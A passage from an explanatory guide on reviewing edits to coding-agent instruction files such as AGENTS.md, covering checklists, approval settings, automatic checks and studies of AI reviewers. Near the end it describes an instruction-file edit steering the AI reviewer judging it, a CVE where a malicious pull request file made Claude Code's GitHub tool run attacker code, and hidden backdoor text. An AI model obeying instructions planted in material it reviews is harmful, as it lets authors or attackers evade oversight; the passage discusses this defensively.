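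Directing reviewers' attention to one part of a change can also make them miss problems elsewhere. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews, and some read the tests before the production code. Those who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and no fewer in the production code, but they noticed fewer maintainability problems in the production code, such as confusing names. A reviewer told to start with AGENTS.md might likewise give less attention to the code that follows. This is another reason to put changes to AGENTS.md in a separate pull request, although doing so only spreads the reviewer's effort over two sittings without adding to it.

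Together, these experiments suggest giving reviewers a short checklist of what to worry about and letting them work in their own way. If the checklist raised detection of faults of judgement from 15% to 50%, roughly what the security instruction achieved, the disciplined team in the earlier estimate would catch about 40% of them instead of 12%. It is unknown whether a checklist for instruction files can do that. Reviewers in the security experiment also heard the warning only once, before a single review, and its effect might wear off by the thirtieth.

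### A checklist for one edit

This one fits on a page and leaves out spelling, formatting and anything else a program can check.

A developer who edits an instruction file should explain in the pull request description what an agent did wrong, with a link to the session or pull request where it happened, and how the edit will prevent it.

REVIEWER, in a comment (answers, not ticks)
1. What will agents do differently after this edit?
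2. What happened when you ran each command and opened each path?
3. Who knows this part of the project best, and do they agree?
4. On what task would it be a mistake to follow this line?
5. Could it expose data, widen permissions or skip a check?
6. Which other instruction files cover this, and do they match?
7. Could a linter, hook or automatic check do this instead?
8. What would go wrong without this line?
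```

Most of the reviewer's questions come from objections that Yang and colleagues collected. Question 2 would have helped at Open Food Facts, a food database, where a reviewer pointed out that a command also ran a full build and a linter that the file didn't mention. Question 3 fits an objection at Decidim, a platform for public consultations, where a warning was out of date because the project had changed how it managed Ruby versions. Question 8 is for lines that only list dependencies or praise clean code.

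Suppose Jonas reviews the edit that replaces `npm test` with `npm run test:unit` in the shop's AGENTS.md. The author writes that agents wait twenty minutes before every commit, and links to a session in which an agent spent two hours on six small commits.

| Question | Jonas's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Difference | Agents will run only the quick tests before committing |
| 2. Commands | It passed in 40 seconds, but ran nothing from `tests/payments/` |
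| 3. Who knows | Mei says the server runs the full suite overnight, not on each pull request |
| 4. Mistake | Any change to refunds |
| 5. Skipped check | Yes, the payment tests |
| 6. Other files | CLAUDE.md still has `npm test`, so nothing changes for Claude Code |
| 7. Automation | The server could run the payment tests on pull requests that touch them |
| 8. Without it | Agents keep waiting twenty minutes per commit |

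The author's complaint is fair, but the edit would let a broken refund reach the main branch and stay there until the overnight run. Jonas requests changes and suggests this instead, in both files:

```
- Run `npm run test:unit` before every commit.
- Before opening a pull request that changes
  `services/payments/`, run `npm test`.
```

The review takes about fifteen minutes, including the message to Mei. The second and third answers were the most useful, and Jonas couldn't have got either from the diff. The new wording still works only if agents follow it, so running the payment tests on the server would be safer.

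If the checklist had asked for ticks, Jonas could have truthfully confirmed that the command runs and approved the edit in a minute. Written answers make such a quick approval harder, though a reviewer can have an agent write them. The author can verify an answer if the checklist asks for the command's output or the name of the colleague consulted. To test whether reviewers still think about the questions, a team can occasionally propose a harmless line with a known fault, make sure nobody merges it, and see whether anyone objects.

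### Deciding whose approval counts

Every step so far depends on the owner personally giving approval, so agents need their own accounts and should not be able to use a person's. Separate accounts aren't enough, because the GitHub permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews, as Manji points out. Manji solves this by listing only people in CODEOWNERS and requiring an owner's approval. Agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals don't satisfy the requirement.

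A few other settings close the remaining gaps:

- **Copilot's approvals.** Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). It is off by default, and a team that turns it on can exclude instruction files by path. It should, because a bad edit to AGENTS.md can influence Copilot's review of it.
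- **Approvals by scripts.** GitHub Actions, the service that runs automatic checks, can also approve pull requests. When GitHub (2022) added a setting to prevent this, it left such approvals allowed by default, so a team should look at what its own setting is.
- **Late changes.** GitHub can dismiss an approval when the author pushes new commits, and can require someone other than the last person to push to approve the final version. Without these, an author can get one line approved and merge another.
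- **Control of the rules.** Only people should be able to change the settings, which means that no agent runs with an administrator's access.

Manji's company hadn't yet adopted separate accounts or the owner rule when the paper came out, so both proposals are sensible but untested. They also can't stop a person from approving whatever an agent recommends.

A team should write down what an approval means. At Manji's company, an approval meant that one engineer had checked the review agents' findings and accepted the change, not necessarily that they had read every line. Instruction edits are short enough that approval could reasonably mean the owner has read every changed line, checked its factual claims and accepts what agents will do as a result.

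An owner who wants something fixed should request changes instead of approving with a condition. The request blocks the merge until the owner approves or someone dismisses the review. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that limits who can dismiss reviews. Teams would be wise to keep pull request authors and agents off that list.

### What it costs

Suppose the shop makes 30 instruction edits a year. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each takes seven and a half hours. Authors spend perhaps ten minutes per edit finding the link and writing the reason, which adds five hours. Four full readings of the file add about an hour and a half. The total is around 14 hours a year, plus the time authors spend waiting.

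If six of the 30 edits are faulty and the team goes from catching 5.8% of faults to the disciplined team's 24%, it would catch about one more fault a year. The team would spend a lot of time to catch that one fault. If the checklist also raised the detection rate for every kind of fault to 50%, the team would catch about two more, at roughly seven hours each. Both figures are at least as uncertain as the earlier estimate.

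Fourteen hours is justified for a fault that would have let agents break refunds for a month, but not for one that would have sent them to the wrong folder for a few seconds. So the full procedure makes most sense for lines about testing, data, permissions and deployment. For a folder name or a formatting preference, an owner's quick look is enough, and the team can fix mistakes when they turn up. The owner has to decide which kind of line it is and may get it wrong. The shop's change to a test command, for example, looked like a minor convenience.

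## Adding automatic checks and tests of agent behaviour

A program can do part of a reviewer's work on an instruction file, and it can run on every edit, including the ones reviewers skip. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at NVIDIA that starts with the simplest checks, which examine the text of every changed skill file. The system tests a skill with live agents only if someone has written tasks for them, a reviewer asks, or a new model becomes available.

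### Checking the text

The simplest check is whether the paths in a file exist. This script looks up every path that the shop's AGENTS.md puts in code marks:

```
grep -o '`[^` ]*/[^` ]*`' AGENTS.md | tr -d '`' | sort -u |
while read -r path; do
  [ -e "$path" ] || echo "Not found: $path"
done
```

If someone added the ten lines proposed earlier, the script would report `test/payments/`, the wrong folder in line 1. It would also report harmless text such as `src/**/*.js`, which is a pattern, not a path. A similar script could compare "Use Node 20" with the version in `package.json`. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests running commands in a clean environment, which would also reveal that the shop's tests need sample data.

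Treude and Baltes used a checker that extracts anything resembling the name of a file, function or constant from the instruction file. It then searches for each name in the code as it was when the instruction file first appeared and as it is now. A name is stale if it was in the earlier code but isn't in the current code. Of 18,048 names that were in the code at the start, 230 had disappeared. The checker ignores names that were never in the code, so it filters out many placeholders but also misses paths that were wrong from the beginning.

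Dos Santos and colleagues used a small Gemini model to find the four smells they couldn't detect by counting lines or commits. For each smell, they gave the model a description of the smell and the whole instruction file, and asked for the offending lines. The prompts for contradictions and unexplained references also included examples.

The model received nothing else from the repository, so it could recognise rules that linters usually enforce but couldn't check whether this project's linter enforced them. If the project's formatter used four spaces, "Indent with two spaces" would contradict it, but the model would still label the instruction a repetition.

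*λ_A* (2026) tests a linter for structured files that configure agents. The share of its warnings that were correct rose from 54% when it read the configuration alone to 96% when it also read the accompanying Python code.

| Check | What it reads | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing paths | Instruction file and repository | 42% |
| Names that have disappeared | Instruction file and code at two dates | 64% |
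| Lint leakage | Instruction file | 93% |
| Blind reference | Instruction file | 87% |
| Skill leakage | Instruction file | 82% |
| Conflicting instructions | Instruction file | 57% |

The first row is from Ghimire and Damian's study. The percentages don't show how many faults each check missed. With false alarms this common, most of these checks should put a warning in the pull request and leave the decision to the file's owner.

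The 200-line limit for bloat has the weakest support. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did without the instruction. It complied for 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65% at 100 lines, 68% at 250 and 64% at 500, differences that chance could explain. The test used one very simple rule and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer current. A long file still costs money in every session and is harder for people to maintain, but a team shouldn't assume that cutting it to 199 lines will make agents follow instructions more reliably.

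McMillan also tried adding a second file that banned comments inside functions. Compliance was 64% with or without it. Contradictory rules can still do harm, because an agent that obeys one breaks the other.

The OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* describes how an instruction file can also contain text that a reviewer doesn't see on screen. An automatic check of the file's characters can flag this text.

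A good score on such checks is weak evidence that a file works. Kevin and colleagues scored 145 skills with about fifty rules, and 94.5% passed. They also had a language model grade the same skills for clarity, and the two sets of scores were barely correlated (0.14). An instruction like "handle errors appropriately" satisfies a rule that checks for words about errors, but it gives the agent nothing specific to do.

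These checks should run on code changes too, since an instruction can become outdated even if nobody edits the instruction file. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that runs at the start of each agent session and warns if recent commits changed part of the code without updating the document that covers it. The project had already run into this problem when an outdated document about combat led an agent to calculate damage from fields the team had replaced. The mistake only showed up in testing.

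### Enforcing a rule outside the file

Some rules don't need to be in prose at all. The shop could replace much of its original AGENTS.md:

| Rule in AGENTS.md | Enforced version |
|---|---|
| Run `npm test` before every commit | The server runs the full suite on pull requests that change `services/payments/` |
| Ask before adding a new dependency | A check fails when `package.json` gains a dependency, until an owner approves it |
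| Never edit files in `migrations/` by hand | A permission setting stops agents from editing that folder |

Enforcing a rule through a setting also makes it easier to review, because someone can test whether it works. For example, they can try to edit a file in `migrations/` and see whether the setting stops them. The test should cover both the shell and the agent's editing tool, since blocking one may not block the other.

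Teams seem to make this move rarely. At Manji's company, only 3 of 45 standing corrections for agents had full technical enforcement.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested a tool that uses language models to turn each rule into a small program. The program might intercept a forbidden command, search for a forbidden code pattern or check which parts of the code import which. When an agent breaks a rule, the program reports the problem and the agent tries again. In 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 projects, 88.3% of the final changes passed all the checks, compared with 67.0% when agents only had the rules to read.

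That comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because the agents received up to five rounds of feedback from the same checks that scored them. The number of bugs fixed, a fairer measure, rose from 159 to 172. However, a model wrote the AGENTS.md files for the experiment, partly from the projects' linter settings, so the rules were probably easier to convert than most.

Automatic conversion also produces false alarms. People checked a sample of the violations the tool reported in existing code and judged about one in six to be wrong. Sharma designed the tool to interpret vague rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the repository. A warning would be safer than a block until an owner has read the generated check.

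Enforcing a bad rule does not correct it. If the shop turned "Run `npm run test:unit` before every commit" into a hook, every agent would run the wrong tests every time, whereas some would previously have ignored the instruction.

A generated check can still help the reviewer before the merge. Sharma suggests running it on the existing code first. For the instruction "Store prices as decimal numbers", the check would flag nearly every price in the shop's payment service, which would alert the reviewer to the conflict.

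### Showing what an edit affects

A diff shows which lines changed, but those changes may have effects elsewhere. *Understanding the Implications of Changes to Build Systems* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2024) presents BuiScout, a tool that traces these effects for CMake build files.

In one of their examples, a build file lists source files, builds a server from the list, reads a second build file and then builds a client from the same list. A developer uses the second file to add source files to the list. The client gets them but the server doesn't, because the tool has already processed the command that defines the server. The diff is a single added line, and nothing in it shows that the server lacks the new files.

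BuiScout compares the build files before and after a change, then follows each changed value to every command that uses it. The researchers ran it on 10,000 changes from ten open-source projects. In 77% of them, it found effects on parts of the build that the developer hadn't edited. The median such change affected 14 unedited commands, nearly all in files outside the diff.

This shows how much a reviewer can't see, but not whether seeing it helps. In 2026 the researchers registered an experiment to test that, publishing their method before collecting the data. Developers will assess build changes with and without BuiScout, and the researchers will compare their accuracy, explanations and the time they take. No results appear to have been published yet.

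There doesn't seem to be a similar tool for instruction files. It couldn't trace effects as exactly, because an agent may ignore the line. But a script could report which products load the file and what a changed command does. For the shop's original edit, the report might look like this:

```
AGENTS.md: test command changed
  Loaded by           Codex, Copilot (Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md)
  npm test            412 tests, 20 minutes
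  npm run test:unit   305 tests, 40 seconds
  No longer run       107 tests, including all of tests/payments/
```

The last line shows a reviewer who has never worked on payments what Jonas had to run the command to find out. Of the checks here, this one would help most with the shop's edit, and it would take an afternoon to write.

### Running agents with and without the edit

The most expensive check is to give agents the same tasks with the old and new files and compare what they do. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) shows how easily a small test can mislead. Griffiths made two identical copies of a VS Code extension, added a twelve-line AGENTS.md to one, and gave Copilot the same two tasks in each.

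After one run per copy, the file seemed to make the harder task 44% slower and 41% more expensive. The medians after five runs per copy reversed this result, with the file reducing the time by 27% on the easier task and by 9% to 10% on the harder one.

Five runs per group is also a small sample. On the harder task, two of the five runs without the file wasted time, for example on a build nobody had asked for, and none of the five runs with the file did. If two of the ten runs were going to waste time with or without the file, both would land in the same group 44% of the time by chance. The article is also on the website of the foundation that looks after AGENTS.md, and the foundation has an interest in the result.

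Griffiths's instruction file had a rule against changing certain files, and no agent changed them in either copy. A test using only the copy with the instruction file would have given the rule a perfect score, even though the agents did just as well without it.

Agents may follow a rule only because it matches what they do by default, which inflates compliance scores. To measure this effect, *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) ran tasks without particular rules and used the results to help identify rules that go against agents' defaults. Across 12 models, overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that went against the defaults. A behaviour test therefore also needs a version of the file with the rule removed.

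A test can also miss a stale instruction if it counts only fixed bugs. In the pyflow case, where the file gave an old location for the tests, Mehtiyev and colleagues compared the stale line with a corrected one and with no line at all. Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs under each version, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 7.8 tool calls with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one. Deleting the stale line did not help, because the model then had to work out how to run the tests.

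A test of a line in an instruction file has to use tasks that the line could affect. A stale file location in another project, cog, had no effect in any of 84 runs because none of the tasks needed that file.

For the shop's edit, a test could go like this:

1. Choose a few tasks that touch refunds, and one that doesn't, to look for side effects.
2. Prepare three versions of AGENTS.md, with the old line, the new line and neither. Keep the code, the prompt, the model and the agent software the same.
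3. Start each run in a fresh copy of the repository, and mix the versions together so that a slow server affects all three alike.
4. Search the record of each run for tests from `tests/payments/` that actually ran before the commit.
5. Run the full suite on the agent's final code and count the broken refunds.

The fourth step should count tests, because a success message isn't enough. In pyflow, false success messages appeared because agents passed the test output through another program to shorten it.

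A program should do the scoring where possible. Huang and colleagues used a language model as judge for most rules. When they rechecked 116 verdicts with a different judge, the two judges agreed on only 62% of them.

Teams can use the same method to test a fix. Xu and Wu added one sentence telling agents to give existing code priority over the instruction file, and agents mostly stopped following outdated conventions. A team should test that sentence with its own rules before adopting it, because agents could also start ignoring rules meant to change the code, such as the ban on importing MUI described earlier.

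### How many runs it takes

Suppose agents follow a rule in 90% of runs with the old wording, and the team wants to know if new wording has lowered that to 70%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, known as 80% power. The number of runs needed for each version is:

```
n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3))²
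    ------------------------------------------------------------
                          (0.9 − 0.7)²

  = (1.109 + 0.460)² / 0.04  ≈  62
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5%, the 0.84 from the 80%, and the 0.8 is the average of the two rates. The two versions need 124 runs between them. At ten minutes each, that is about 21 hours of agent time, although the runs can happen side by side. Smaller differences cost far more:

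| Drop in adherence | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 20 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |

A shortcut such as "merge if it passes five times in a row" is a weak test. A rule that agents follow 70% of the time has a 17% chance of passing (0.7^5 ≈ 0.168). A rule that they follow 90% of the time has only a 59% chance, so the shortcut would also reject many good rules. Nine runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the 70% rule fail at least once.

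Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If the shop's edit cut the share of runs that include payment tests from 90% to 10%, about seven runs per version would usually be enough.

Rules that apply many times in a session also need fewer runs to test. Three of McMillan's five tasks produced an average of 15 or more functions per session, and each function was a separate chance to add the comment. With 50 sessions per version, the study had at least a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 15 percentage points. A rule about what to do before committing may apply only once per session, so it would need more runs.

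Test runs should cover more than one task. In McMillan's study, compliance ranged from 45% when the agent rearranged an existing sidebar to 84% when it wrote a new button. A team that tested only the button task would greatly overestimate compliance on the sidebar task.

For most edits, 124 runs are too many to add to a fifteen-minute review. They make sense for a rule about deployment or customer data that can't be enforced another way, and for a few important rules whenever the team changes models.

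### Which faults each check reaches

Here are the nine faulty lines from the shop's proposed edit again, with the cheapest check that could expose each one.

| Line | Cheapest useful check | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong folder | Look up the path | Nothing |
| 2. Node 20 | Compare with `package.json` | Which version is right |
| 3. Two-space indentation | Compare with the formatter's settings | Whether the repetition matters |
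| 4. Unit tests cover refunds | List the tests the command runs | Nothing |
| 5. Decimal prices | Search the code for prices in cents | Whether the team wants to switch back |
| 6. Missing sample data | Run the tests in a clean environment | Nothing |
| 7. Logging the whole request | Run agents and search the logs for card numbers | What the logs may contain |
| 8. Clean code | Run agents with and without the line | Whether to keep a harmless line |
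| 9. Asking before payment changes | Count how often agents stop to ask | Whether the interruptions are worth it |

Line 7 is less well covered than it looks, because someone has to think of searching the logs for card numbers, and anyone who does would probably have objected to the line when reading it.

Suppose agents stop to ask in 60 of 62 payment tasks with the rule on line 9 and in 2 of 62 without it. That would show that the rule works, but not whether the shop should have it, which depends on how often agents break refunds, what a broken refund costs and how much the developers mind the interruptions. The other checks have the same limit, because they compare a rule with a file, the code or what agents do, and a rule can match all three and still be a bad idea.

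A test can sometimes support deleting a rule, if agents behave the same without it. This works for "Write clean, maintainable code" but is risky for rules against rare disasters. In Griffiths's test, agents without AGENTS.md left the protected files alone in all ten runs, but that result is also consistent with agents touching those files in up to a quarter of sessions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each rule an owner, a reason, a trigger for reviewing it and a condition for deleting it. For line 9, the shop might write that Mei should delete the rule once the payment tests run on every pull request.

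## Using AI reviewers

With most automatic checks, a person still has to decide whether a rule is right for the project. An AI reviewer might take over part of that decision, because it can read the change, explore the repository and explain an objection in plain language. So far, AI reviewers have mostly commented on things other than whether a rule suits the project.

### What they comment on

In the study of 2,870 pull requests, AI reviewers left 2,042 comments on instruction files. Yang and colleagues judged 57.4% of these substantive, compared with 73.9% of human reviewers' comments. Another 39.5% of the AI comments only summarised the change, usually file by file. Such a summary can make a pull request look reviewed when nobody has evaluated the instruction.

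AI reviewers comment on the instruction file more often than people do. Among pull requests reviewed only by AI, 70% had a comment on the file and 40% had a substantive one, compared with 47% and 27% among those reviewed only by people. If a team's main problem is that reviewers skip the file, an AI reviewer seems to help, but AI and human reviewers raise very different concerns.

| Concern | Share of AI reviewers' comments | Share of people's comments |
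|---|---|---|
| Structure and formatting | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Consistency | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Executability | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| Security | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Completeness | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Triviality | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Overreach | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Stale content | 0.2% | 2.8% |

Some of the AI reviewers' comments are useful. In ng-in-viewport, a component for web pages, one noticed that the required Node.js version didn't match `package.json`, the same fault as in line 2 of the online shop's proposed edit. In tambo, another found a link that was broken because it used the wrong capital letters. Other comments are minor, such as one in GitHub's primer/react that pointed out the typo "multpile". The researchers checked whether people's concerns were valid but didn't check the AI reviewers' concerns, so it isn't known how many of those were mistaken.

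Human and AI reviewers also raise few of the same concerns when they review the same edit. Both had commented on 139 pull requests with an AI-written instruction file, and in 109 of these, only a person raised a particular concern. The study doesn't report how many had a concern that only an AI reviewer raised, and that number could be just as high.

### How many human concerns they recover

These comments show what AI reviewers choose to mention, which depends on how their makers and users set them up. To find out what they could catch, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from the concerns that people had raised:

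1. They took the human concerns they had already validated and rebuilt each pull request as it stood when people reviewed it. This worked for 446 pull requests, with 1,912 concerns.
2. They ran the review command of three products on each one: OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each product got the full repository before and after the change, along with the pull request's title and description.
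3. They turned off web access and trimmed the repository's history, so that a product couldn't look up what happened next.
4. Two people compared each AI review with the human concerns. To count a match, they had to quote a passage from the AI review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The wording and the suggested fix could differ.

| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
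|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |
| Completeness | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Triviality | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Executability | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Overreach | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Structure and formatting | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallucinated content | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the three products recovered 132 concerns (6.9%). In 347 of the 446 pull requests, they recovered none.

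Some of the AI reviewers' mistakes were worse than making no comment. An instruction file proposed for Azure's software kit for Go referred to an old `services/` folder that didn't exist, and a human reviewer objected. OpenCode listed the same passage as a strength, under the heading "Correct folder structure", because it told agents to use `sdk/` instead of the old folder. OpenCode had the whole repository and could have checked whether the folder existed. In another case, the developer who wrote an instruction file for NVIDIA's Curator had decided to cover only Python 3.12 and leave out graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite on both points. Yang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common such mistakes are.

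### Whether the limit is in the task

Yang and colleagues conclude that "the ceiling is a property of the *task*, not of any one model". The benchmark doesn't establish that.

Its biggest gap is that it has no score for a second human reviewer. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues showed that people differ a lot in what they notice. Another group of maintainers reviewing the same 446 pull requests would also miss many of the 1,912 concerns, especially the 648 about missing content, because a reviewer can nearly always ask for something else. They would surely recover more than 4% of the concerns, but nobody knows whether they would recover 15% or 60%.

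The AI reviewers also got no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how useful their reviews were, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

The formatting results fit least well with the explanation that these products are limited by poor judgement. Formatting needs the least judgement of all the concerns, and AI reviewers raise it most often on real pull requests, about 390 times in this sample. Yet the three products recovered only 2 of the 76 formatting concerns that people raised. OpenCode and Claude Code each recovered a larger share of the overreach concerns, 5 of 98, although overreach needs a lot of judgement. If judgement were the limit, the products should have recovered a much larger share of the formatting concerns than of the overreach concerns.

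A more likely explanation for the formatting result is that the products aren't designed to report such things. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that on GitHub, Codex flags only issues at its two highest priority levels, and mentions typos in documentation only if a team asks for it. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes accepting somewhat lower recall, the share of real problems found, in exchange for fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a similar default for its managed service, which looks for bugs that would break production. The benchmark may have run versions with different defaults, but Codex behaved much as these descriptions suggest. About a third of its reviews (141 of 446) were under 600 characters and didn't engage with the instructions at all.

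The small overlap between products also suggests that they could find more concerns. From the published totals, 105 of the 132 recovered concerns came from only one product, and 3 came from all three. Each product ran only once, so some of what it found was probably luck, and further runs would add to the total.

The concerns that all three products missed weren't mainly trivial, since authors had acted on 71% of them, compared with 55% of those that the products found. Weak models can't fully explain the misses either, because GPT-5.5 does far better at reviewing code.

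All three models now have successors, which would probably score higher, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark with newer models. A more important test would be to tell the reviewer that it is judging an instruction file and give it the 16 concerns to look for. Nobody seems to have done this either, and until someone does, the result is best read as describing what three products did by default in 2026.

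A team can run a small version of that test itself. It could give its AI reviewer the ten lines proposed for the shop, first with the default settings and then with a list of concerns, and repeat each run several times. Because the faults are planted, the team knows what is wrong with each line and can avoid most of the argument about whether the reviewer's comments match the faults.

### Recall on code

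AI reviewers score much higher on benchmarks of code review, though each benchmark measures something different.

CRBugBench comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft. The benchmark has 1,000 public pull requests, each with a bug that people found during review or after the merge. An AI reviewer succeeds if the bug is among its top five findings.

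*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned human review comments into tests. A coding agent revises the code using only the AI review, and the review succeeds if the revised code passes the test. For *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Nutanix traced known bugs in Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them and had language models judge whether a review identified the bug.

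| Benchmark | What the reviewer has to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Any valid concern a person raised | 1.3% to 3.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Code issues a person raised and a test can check | 20.1% to 32.1% |
| Pereira and colleagues | A known bug | 8.1% for Gemini Code Assist, about 33% for the best systems |
| CRBugBench, GPT-5.5 | A known bug | 63.3% before merge, 47.8% after |
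| CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 | A known bug | 79.6% before merge, 64.2% after |

This table doesn't show that AI reviewers are 20 times better at code. Zhang and colleagues kept only 234 of 1,313 human comments. They removed those a test couldn't settle, then those describing problems a coding agent couldn't fix even when given the comment. The same filter would remove most objections to an instruction file, including nearly all objections about whether a rule should exist. CRBugBench also leaves out comments on style, naming and similar matters. Its researchers argue that unfiltered human comments are a poor answer key, since code authors accept some nitpicks out of politeness and reviewers overlook valid points.

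Filtering doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Executability concerns are the instruction-file concerns most like bugs, because someone can test whether a command or path works, yet the best products recovered only 9 of 134 (6.7%). They may not check whether a path in AGENTS.md is broken, or may not treat a broken one as worth reporting.

AI reviewers that score low on tests can still write useful comments. Zhang and colleagues read 92 comments from the four tools they tested and judged 84% of them useful, although each tool had passed less than a third of the tests. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist had a recall of only 8.1%, but 78% of its comments were useful. So a team can't judge how many faults its AI reviewer misses by how helpful it finds the comments.

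Recall on code is rising quickly. On CRBugBench, the best result averaged over both kinds of bug rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July. But the results also suggest that instruction files will remain harder to review than code, because most faults in an instruction depend on something outside the diff. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff, and recall fell by up to 25.5 percentage points in two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff.

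The reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Only 8% of their steps ran code. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described it as working. OpenCode seems to have made the same mistake when it praised the Azure file.

### A reviewer that follows the file it is judging

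AI reviewers also take guidance from the instruction files they review. Codex looks for AGENTS.md files and follows any review guidelines in them, using the file closest to each changed file. This is convenient for reviewing code, but an edit to AGENTS.md can change how the reviewer treats that edit.

Imagine that the pull request changing the shop's test command also adds this line:

```
- In reviews, report only bugs that customers could notice.
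```

A developer tired of comments about spelling might write this in good faith. If the AI reviewer loads the edited file, it has a reason not to flag the test command. An attacker could write a more direct instruction.

Copilot has this problem because it now reads instruction files, including path-specific instructions and skills, from the author's branch. GitHub announced this change in *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026), and the same update added REVIEW.md, GEMINI.md and CLAUDE.md to the files Copilot reads.

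Yang and colleagues report that the AI reviewers in their benchmark sometimes obeyed rules they were supposed to judge, but don't say how often. They also didn't compare these reviewers with ones that hadn't loaded the edited file, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The remedy is to load the reviewer's rules from the trusted branch that would receive the change, and to give the reviewer the edit only as text to examine. Anthropic made a similar correction after a security flaw in the tool that runs Claude Code on GitHub pull requests. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an attacker could open a pull request containing a malicious `.mcp.json` file, which lists the outside tools Claude Code should start. If the tool then processed that pull request, the attacker's code could run and steal passwords and keys. Since version 1.0.74, the tool has restored that file and the `.claude` folder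 from the trusted branch before starting. A team should check whether its own tool does the same for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

For an edit that changes only instruction files, a team can do this with any reviewer that runs on its own machines:

```
git fetch origin
git diff origin/main...edit-branch > /tmp/edit.diff
git switch --detach origin/main
```

The reviewer then starts in a copy of the main branch, loads the rules already in force there, and reviews `/tmp/edit.diff`. With this setup, nobody can try out new review rules before merging them, which is why GitHub did the opposite. The protection is also incomplete, because the model still reads the edit, and text in a diff can mislead it just as the code comment did in Selenium.

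### What happens when only AI reviews

AI review of AI-written changes is already common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests by coding agents that had an AI review, about 9% of the agent-written pull requests it could identify. In 208,145 of them, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. The dataset records only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed many of these pull requests too.

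An AI product that reviews its own work might repeat its own misunderstanding. OpenAI's evidence is mildly reassuring for code. Authors changed their code after 46% of Codex's comments on pull requests that Codex had written, and after 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. No one seems to have made this comparison for instruction files.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared the outcomes of coding agents' pull requests that reviewers had commented on without formally approving them or requesting changes. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on and closed 34.9% without merging. They merged 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on and closed 21.6% without merging. The rest were still open.

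The merge rate doesn't measure the quality of either the change or the review, because a project can correctly close a bad pull request or mistakenly merge an edit that nobody understood. A lack of human comments may mean that the maintainers had no interest in the change, in which case the AI review had little to do with the outcome. Some of the "AI reviewers" were security scanners, including GitHub's, which had commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests.

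Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for part of the difference. In 60.2% of those 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments raised what they considered an important problem. But they didn't examine the merged pull requests this way, so the comments there may have been just as noisy.

Developers seem to take less notice of AI reviewers than of human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. A correct objection from an AI reviewer to an instruction may therefore go unanswered unless someone is responsible for reading it.

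### Dividing the work

People and AI reviewers find different problems in code as well. On CRBugBench, combining human review with the best AI reviewer would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the AI reviewer alone. (People alone caught about half, but only because the researchers chose half the bugs from human reviews.) People were better at catching maintainability problems, and AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs. For instruction files, the evidence supports a split like this:

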